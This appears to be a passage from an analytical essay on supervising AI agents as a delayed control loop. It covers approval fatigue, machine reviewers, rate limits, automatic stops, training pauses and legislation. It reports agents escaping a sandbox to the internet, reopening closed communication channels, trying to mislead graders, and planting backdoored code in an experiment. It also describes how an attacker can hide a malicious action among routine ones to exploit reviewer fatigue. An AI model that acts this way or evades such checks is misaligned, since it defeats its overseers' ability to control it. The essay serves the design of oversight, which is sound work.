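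Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too optimistic. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, concludes that the older models are, because neglect time mixes up what a robot can do with how people behave. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, offer a more accurate model that accounts for the human element. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out, and that teams get much more done when robots are served in a better order than first come, first served. Those findings come from mathematics and simulation, whereas real supervisors have to remember what each machine was doing, so for them I would trust the more pessimistic finding.

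Fan-out also measures productivity, not safety. A longer neglect time lets one person run more agents, but it gives a fault longer to develop before anyone looks. Suppose a person visits ten agents in turn and spends three minutes on each. If the agents keep acting between visits, the person won't see a fault that starts just after a visit for nearly half an hour. Under Åström's rule, the person could contain only faults that take about an hour or more to double.

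### How long agents run before a person steps in

The best available survey of deployed agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covers 86 systems in production or pilot use and includes interviews with 20 development teams. Of the 60 systems for which developers answered the question, 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. The teams had often set these limits deliberately, giving up some capability to make the agents more reliable. Two-thirds of the systems were allowed minutes or longer to respond, so waiting for a person would often have been acceptable.

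Ten steps may take seconds or an hour, so the figure cannot be converted into a loop delay. Pan and colleagues drew respondents largely from their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey ended in October 2025, and agents have taken on longer tasks since then.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports that people using Zafin's agent system to develop software still had to steer, correct or guide the work an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of 2. Each request took an average of 7.8 cycles of work, counting both the agents' and the people's.

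The largest data set, from Claude Code, appears in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per message for people who knew the subject well and five for novices, so the people best able to spot a mistake had more to check each time.

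In each turn, the agent also wrote an average of 2,400 words, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median turn at about 45 seconds. With these figures, the fan-out formula gives about 1.1, so a person who read everything could supervise only one agent and would work more slowly than it. The calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median from a different study, but it suggests that anyone running several agents skips most of what the agents write.

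Anthropic groups managing other agents with testing code, and only 5 percent of these sessions were mainly about either one. This understates how much agents supervise agents, because the study excludes sessions without a user present, a substantial share of all activity.

### From approving to interrupting

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with 750 sessions of experience run more than 40 percent of their sessions with full automatic approval, about twice the share among new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users move away from approving actions in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

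That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many problems users caught, because nobody counted the turns that needed an interruption. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, those users corrected the agent during about 3 percent of turns.

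Monitoring also has to cover longer stretches of work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the drop in interventions may mean only that the agent needed less help.

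People were less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Agents partly make up for this by pausing to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. People can notice these pauses immediately, but the pauses depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure.

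### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing many requests makes people worse at reviewing, whereas the queue formula assumes that a busy reviewer works as well as a rested one. People who approve request after request develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over a longer period, they also lose the skills they need to judge the work, because the agent now does it. The paper summarises this as "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases when they are most needed.

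They also describe how the problem can reinforce itself. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, a tired reviewer's approvals reward plans that are easy to skim and sound confident. The agent then produces more such plans, and reviewers look even less closely.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no experiment. It suggests measurable signs that human review is weakening. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The most direct test is to plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it.

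Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent for testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

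The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may have another cause. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them more careless than real users. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing manual approval in its own product. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the low starting rate, which shows that most testers missed the command before they had much time to tire.

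Such a low catch rate would do little against a fault that multiplies. If each bad action that gets through leads to two more, reviewers must catch more than half of them to stop the growth. If they catch 13.6 percent, each generation is still about 1.7 times as large as the last.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents and 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. The gap is partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but people also seem to look harder when asked less often. Many avoid the small requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

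Other research on people supports the same conclusion less directly. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked overseeing AI to mental fatigue, more errors and a greater wish to quit. The study did not measure how many dangerous actions tired reviewers let through. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, notes that reviewing every action removes much of an agent's value, and that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

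One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a multi-step plan as it runs, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence of adaptation. The tester study covered only single sessions, so it cannot show whether overseers lose their skills over months.

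### A model in which more review is less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more items can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when this happens, with a formula in place of human reviewers.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge, and 23 had a disguised purpose. A guard program used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

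The reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of actions already reviewed, and on a capacity C:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 · (ℓ − C) when ℓ is above C, but never less than 0.2

A reviewer's reliability is 1 up to their capacity, C. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions, is catching only half of the dangerous ones by the 50th, and catches a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions should be escalated to let the least danger through.

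| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through than escalating about two-thirds. Escalating less helps because the actions the guard doesn't escalate are mostly safe, and skipping them leaves the reviewer less tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan calls the result a direct consequence of assuming that reviewers tire, but fatigue alone would not produce it. Even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so if the guard's scores were random, every extra review would still help a little.

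The model also has only one reviewer, who never takes a break. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 actions, divided the 125 actions equally, none would tire, and escalating everything would catch every dangerous action. So the result supports limiting how many actions each person reviews, but not reducing the total reviewed regardless of how many reviewers there are.

An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 routine actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time under either guard.

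The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. Turan asked a language model to judge the actions as three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. All the results also rest on the same 125 actions.

Turan's main suggestion for further work is to measure the fatigue curve in people. Anthropic's tester study, published two months later, gives two rough points on it. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70 percent over a session, close to the decline Turan assumed, but the rate started at 17 percent, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100 percent. If real reviewers resembled the testers, at least 83 percent of the dangerous actions would get through at any escalation rate.

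### A guarantee that survives delay

A theoretical result from 2026 seems to suggest that delay hardly matters. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study an agent that chooses between possible actions, one of which is always a safe default such as doing nothing. Several overseers score each action, and the agent pays a penalty for actions that they score very differently from the default. A number λ sets the size of the penalty, and the system adjusts it after each decision:

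new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the designer will accept, and η is the step size. A harmful outcome makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. If reports of losses arrive up to D decisions late, the average loss after t + 1 decisions is at most

α + ((λₛ − λ₀)/η + D + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λₛ is the value at which the agent always chooses the safe default. With a delay of 50 decisions, the D term adds up to 5 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and half a point after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

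The proof works because once the agent's caution, λ, passes λₛ, the agent takes only the safe default and causes no further losses. Delayed reports raise λ to that level later, but this adds at most D losses of at most 1 each. Because that limit is fixed, the added loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

In an experiment with 300 real software problems, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. The system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0 percent of cases, matching its target of 5 percent. It solved 14.3 percent of the problems, compared with 29.0 percent without oversight and 12.0 percent with the safe default alone. The system learned of each loss immediately, so the experiment did not test the bound for delayed reports.

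Overman and Bayati's guarantee does not contradict the instability theorems, because it bounds an average, while the theorems describe whether a deviation stays bounded over time. Their system could let through 50 harmful actions in a row, be overcautious for the next 950 decisions and still meet a 5 percent target. It could also oscillate the whole time and meet the target.

More importantly, losses in this setting do not grow while the corrector waits. Each loss is capped at 1, so at most 50 units of harm can go unseen while 50 reports are late, as with a steady drift. If each harmful action doubled the size of the next, the losses would soon exceed the cap and the proof would no longer apply. The proof would also fail if an earlier action had removed the safe default, for example by starting a process that continues whatever the agent does next. Overman and Bayati say that their method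 is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

For refunds slightly above policy or occasional errors in routine code, the average may be what matters, and a slow reviewer can then be good enough. But this requires the delay to have an upper limit, and an overloaded reviewer's delay keeps growing. If 21 items arrive each hour and the reviewer handles 20, the backlog grows by one item for every 20 reviewed. The term for delay then levels off at about 5 percentage points instead of shrinking to zero.

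## Evidence on remedies: faster monitors, slower systems, layered loops

A team that is falling behind a fault can catch up if it responds sooner, if the agents slow down, if the fault spreads less easily, or if each correction repairs more. Some of these changes help more than others. In an earlier example, the number of corrupted records doubled every hour and a team could repair 60 an hour. With a loop delay of three hours, the team could recover only if the fault began with 10 or fewer records. The table shows how that 10-record limit changes when one quantity is doubled or halved.

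| Change | Ways to achieve it | Largest initial fault the team can recover from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 records | |
| Twice the repair rate | Bulk rollback, more staff | 21 records | Bulk repairs also undo good work |
| Half the loop delay | Machine reviewers, faster alerts | 30 records | False alarms |
| Agents work at half speed | Rate limits, approval gates | 61 records | Harmless work slows too |
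| Each action spreads the fault half as much | Fewer shared files and passwords | 61 records | Agents cooperate less |

The last two rows match because the growth rate is the number of actions per hour multiplied by how much the average action adds to the fault, so halving either one halves the growth rate. The order of the rows depends on the delay. If the delay were close to zero, doubling the repair rate would help as much as halving the growth rate.

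### Machine reviewers

A machine reviewer shortens the loop delay by checking an agent's actions as they occur. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding agent. When the agent attempts an action that requires elevated permissions, a second model examines the request before it runs and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without auto-review. OpenAI later tested auto-review on records of some of those runs in preliminary experiments and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is encouraging because OpenAI's staff took eleven and a half days to notice that the agents had reached the internet.

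OpenAI gives no percentage, however, and whether "most" is enough depends on what the missed actions lead to. Suppose each missed dangerous action leads to three more attempts. If the reviewer catches 60 percent, each round of attempts is 1.2 times as large as the last, and the fault keeps growing. If it catches 89 percent, as Anthropic's automated check did in the tester study, each round is about a third as large as the last.

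Testing a reviewer on old records also cannot show how the agents would have responded to it. A blocked agent might have given up or looked for another route, as the July agents did after OpenAI closed the first routes. Auto-review checks only requests for elevated permissions. In May, agents built their first message board using a shared login that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, so such a reviewer might not have examined that step.

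Machine review also has drawbacks. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, a column for software developers, argues that if every step has to pass through a control system, delays accumulate, false alarms block harmless work, and a failure of the control system stops everything. Teams may then quietly bypass the controls. The column gives no measurements, but a simple calculation illustrates the burden of false alarms. If an automated reviewer wrongly flags one request in 200, a hundred agents making 1,000 requests each would trigger 500 false alarms. A person spending three minutes on each would need 25 hours to clear them.

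### Why the inner loop must be faster

People cannot check every decision a machine reviewer makes, but they can adjust the reviewer, for example by making it stricter or by limiting the tools it lets agents use. The reviewer is then a fast inner loop and the people who adjust it are a slower outer loop, similar to reflex and planning in the mountain-bike model.

The outer loop can cause trouble if it is too fast. After someone changes the reviewer's settings, the results take time to settle. Anyone who changes the settings again before then is reacting to a deviation that the reviewer was already removing, like the bather who keeps turning the tap.

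A small model shows how much faster the inner loop has to be. Let x be the deviation that remains with the reviewer at work, and r the level towards which the current settings are moving it. The inner loop closes the gap between them at rate a, and the people outside lower r at a rate K times the deviation they see:

x′ = a · (r − x)

r′ = −K · x

Combining the two gives x″ + a·x′ + a·K·x = 0. A deviation that simply decays has the form e^(−st), and putting this into the equation gives

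s = (a ± √(a² − 4aK)) / 2

The square root is real only if a is at least 4K, so the inner loop must be at least four times as fast as the outer one to avoid overshoot. The deviation overshoots by 16 percent of its original size if the two loops are equally fast, and by 44 percent if the inner loop is a quarter as fast as the outer one.

If a change to the reviewer's settings takes about a day to show most of its effect, then a is 1 per day, and the people outside should correct at most a quarter of the deviation per day. This model leaves out any delay in the reports they receive. Such a delay would require an even lower rate of correction.

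Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a rule for the outer loop based on *error budgets*. An error budget is the number of failures an operator will tolerate over a period. Engineers who run large websites already use such budgets for outages, and Telukunta and colleagues would apply them to the quality of agents' decisions. If an operator tolerates 100 wrong refunds a month and the agents make 60 in the first week, the agents lose some of their autonomy until their record improves.

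The rule would work poorly if the operator learned of wrong refunds only when customers complained weeks later. The operator might then restrict agents that had already improved and give more freedom to agents that had just become worse. Telukunta and colleagues classified publicly documented failures and found that 82 percent involved more than one level, such as a single agent and the people supervising it. This supports having more than one layer of control, but they did not test error budgets on agents, so it does not show that this particular rule works.

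### When the reviewer goes wrong

A machine reviewer can also fail. It may share the blind spots of the agents it checks, become less accurate as they change, or be deceived. In the July tests, agents sometimes tried to convince the automated graders that they had solved a task honestly. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed by agents to alter their records affected the logs that graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. But if a second machine is needed to monitor the reviewer, it will need monitoring too.

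One reply is that people can watch the reviewer even when they cannot watch the agents, because its errors may change much more slowly. Suppose a reviewer misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, and its operators plant 50 harmless imitations among the real requests each day. They would expect it to miss five or six a day. If the miss rate doubled, it would miss about eleven, and within two days the operators could be fairly sure that the increase was not due to chance. If they needed another day to fix the reviewer, the loop delay would be three days. By Åström's rule of thumb, they could contain a rising miss rate only if it took at least about six days to double.

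The operators would have to check only 50 results a day, however many actions the agents took. The outer loop can therefore keep its pace as the number of agents grows, while a person approving individual actions could not keep up.

The reply holds only if the reviewer's errors change slowly. They can jump when a company updates the reviewer or the agents, so operators would need to test each new version before using it. They could also grow quickly if an agent found a weakness in the reviewer and others copied it. Cheating spread this way in Vaid's experiments. Among agents that share information, such copying could double the miss rate within hours.

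Adding a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 11 percent of dangerous actions would both miss about 1.2 percent if their errors were unrelated, but 11 percent if their errors were identical. According to research surveyed by Telukunta and colleagues, agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully reliable.

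### Slowing the system down

A rate limit lengthens the doubling time of any fault that spreads through an agent's actions. Suppose agents take 60 actions a minute and a fault doubles every 600 actions, or every ten minutes. By Åström's rule, people have just under five minutes to correct it. With a limit of five actions a minute, the fault would double every two hours and people would have almost an hour, but harmless work would also take twelve times as long.

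The limit slows the system much less if it applies only to actions that can spread a fault, such as messages to other agents, changes to shared files and the creation of new accounts. It also has to apply to the group of agents as a whole. OpenAI trains its models to launch helper agents for parts of a task, and an agent could get around a limit on its own actions by launching more helpers.

Permissions cap the harm instead of slowing its growth. If an agent can issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each, it cannot lose more than $10,000 a day on refunds, even if nobody is watching. PocketOS lost its database because its agent had an access key with no such limit.

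A limit on AI agents helps only if they can't get past it, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs in July. OpenAI now blocks high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that fetches web content needed for specific tasks. It runs untrusted code from its models in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Other research needs case-by-case approval to fetch live web content, so researchers who depend on that content have to wait.

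Permissions and approval gates can work together. Stack Overflow's column recommends a "fast path" for routine, reversible work and a "slow path" for actions with more serious consequences. On the fast path, agents act without asking, within permissions that people can withdraw. The slow path requires approval before an agent affects outside systems, uses sensitive data or tries a tool in a new way. If an agent's behaviour drifts, its overseers can narrow the fast path, for instance by taking away a tool, and reserve a complete stop for emergencies.

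Gates then handle sudden jumps and monitoring handles gradual deviations, as the theory recommends, but someone has to decide in advance which actions to gate and which to monitor. An action that looks routine can be irreversible, such as deleting stored data when the backups are in the same place.

### Stopping when nobody answers

Another way to limit delay is to stop the system automatically if nobody responds to an alert. If the system stops after 30 minutes without a response, a fault that doubles every hour grows only 1.4-fold, instead of 256-fold over an eight-hour night. OpenAI is working on such a stop for its evaluations, and exchanges already pause trading automatically.

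Systems that stop by default will sometimes stop unnecessarily. If an unnecessary stop costs $1,000 and a real fault would cause $50,000 of damage before someone arrived, stopping by default is worthwhile when more than one alert in 50 is real. The case for stopping is stronger when a fault multiplies, because waiting allows much more damage. It is weaker for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping might leave the data in a worse state than finishing the job. Its operators would need to define safe stopping points beforehand.

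Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, which deals with part of this problem. The article sets no deadline for using it and does not require the system to stop by itself when nobody responds. A stop function mainly shortens the time needed to act. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test run on 27 June, but they decided it was unnecessary.

The EU has postponed the requirement until 2 December 2027 or, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Even then, Gardhouse and colleagues point out, agents will not necessarily count as high-risk. An AI system counts as high-risk if it falls under certain product safety laws or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education, so a general coding agent would usually not qualify.

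### Reducing spread and correcting in bulk

If agents pick up faults from each other, letting each one learn from fewer teammates lowers the growth rate of faults without slowing the agents' other work. The model by Xie and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could help. In teams whose agents broadcast to each other, an agent adopted an error from a given teammate with a probability of about 0.37 per round. The table uses their formula for the early spread of an error, ignoring the few agents that drop the error on their own. The last column gives the share of affected agents that a corrector would have to fix each round to stop the growth.

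| Teammates each agent reads | Doubling time | Share to correct each round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 rounds | No share is enough |
| 2 | 1.3 rounds | 74% |
| 1 | 2.2 rounds | 37% |

When each agent reads three others, even a corrector that fixed every affected agent after each round would not stop the error from spreading, because each agent would already have passed it to an average of 1.1 others. If each agent read only one other, fixing a little over a third of the affected agents each round would be enough. These figures assume that an agent is no more likely to believe a teammate when it reads fewer of them, which nobody has tested. Agents that read less of each other's work would also miss useful information.

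Closing a channel may not stop agents from communicating when they have a reason to. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared server in early July, agents started a new message board on it within three days. OpenAI therefore also plans to train models to resist messages from unverified channels.

The company is also setting thresholds for correcting deviations during training. Depending on a deviation's severity, developers will contain it immediately, correct it during the training run or correct it before the next run. With such thresholds in place earlier, developers might have caught the rise in probing that OpenAI discovered only after the July incident.

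The remaining option is to make each correction stronger. Someone who can stop every run of one type with a single command needs no more time for a thousand agents than for one. OpenAI is still developing tools for this, so there is no record yet of how well they work. Such a command also stops harmless runs of the same type, so the people in charge may hesitate to use it.

### Pausing training

Companies and governments can also slow the development of new models, which gives overseers more time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing development but not stopping it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

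In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage that dates the delay from November to January.

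Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

A waiting period works by adding delay to a self-amplifying process. Delay weakens a loop that corrects deviations, but it also slows one that amplifies them. Suppose AI capability, x, grows only because AI models do research, and that companies can use each model only after a wait of D:

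x′(t) = p · x(t−D)

If capability grows as e^(rt), then r = p·e^(−rD), where D is the wait and p is the growth rate without one, so a longer wait slows growth. Capability that would double every four months without a wait would take 4.3 months with a 14-day wait and 5.2 months with a 60-day wait. The real effect could be smaller, because human researchers and additional computing power also contribute to progress.

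*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives more detailed estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if companies kept up the waiting period throughout.

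| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The gain is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's figures as medians of wide distributions.

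The same group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure and align one model, but it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

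Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. Even if six more generations of models came before a loss of control, the waits would total only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to cause a catastrophe should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and believes very low risk would require years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

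The value of a waiting period also depends on what people do with it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test a new model during the wait, before their own staff use it for anything else. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. If a fault took as long to notice as the July escape at OpenAI, developers would find it just before the end of a 14-day wait and have little time to correct it.

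The proposal includes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage, an auditor could allow early use of a newer model to counter it. Without this exception, the wait would also delay the newer model used to counter the damage.

A company that waits alone also gives its competitors time to catch up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies pointed to this pressure and said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

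### Legislation and the pace of AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. METR's measurements of AI progress allow a more exact comparison. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is an estimate of how long an expert would need. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length.

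Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passes, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If the bill passed today and the trend continued, time horizons would double five times before those measures took effect, and the longest would reach about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

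That figure is sensitive to the growth rate. In early 2026, METR put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which would give a six-fold increase over 18 months. METR also noted that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Its task set then included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of these and had estimated the rest.

The 32-fold increase in capability shows how much the systems may change before the law applies, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they will do, because deviation need not grow in proportion to capability. More capable agents may follow instructions better, and in Vaid's experiments one recent model never copied a cheat. But an agent that can work alone for months has more time to go wrong between reviews, and its mistakes can have larger consequences.

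Lawmakers can also offset some of their slowness by acting on predictions. A law that lists the dangerous features of today's models may be out of date when it takes effect, but one that gives an agency the power to set and change limits can remain useful. The SAFE AI Act would make Congress the slow outer loop and CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, a faster loop inside it. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require a specified level of human oversight.

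Legislators would still have to foresee what kind of system the agency will face. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is often untrue of agents. Implementing a law takes further time. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines choices the state still faced a year later about how to implement it.

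Governments can act much faster when they already have the authority. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department didn't have to wait for a new law, but customers lost access to the models for 19 days, until 1 July.

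A quick reversal could mean that the order was a mistake or that it had served its purpose, and one case cannot show that governments tend to overreact. The case is evidence that an outer loop can act within weeks if someone has set up the means beforehand. The SAFE AI Act would add to those means by giving the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, well before the 18 months were over.
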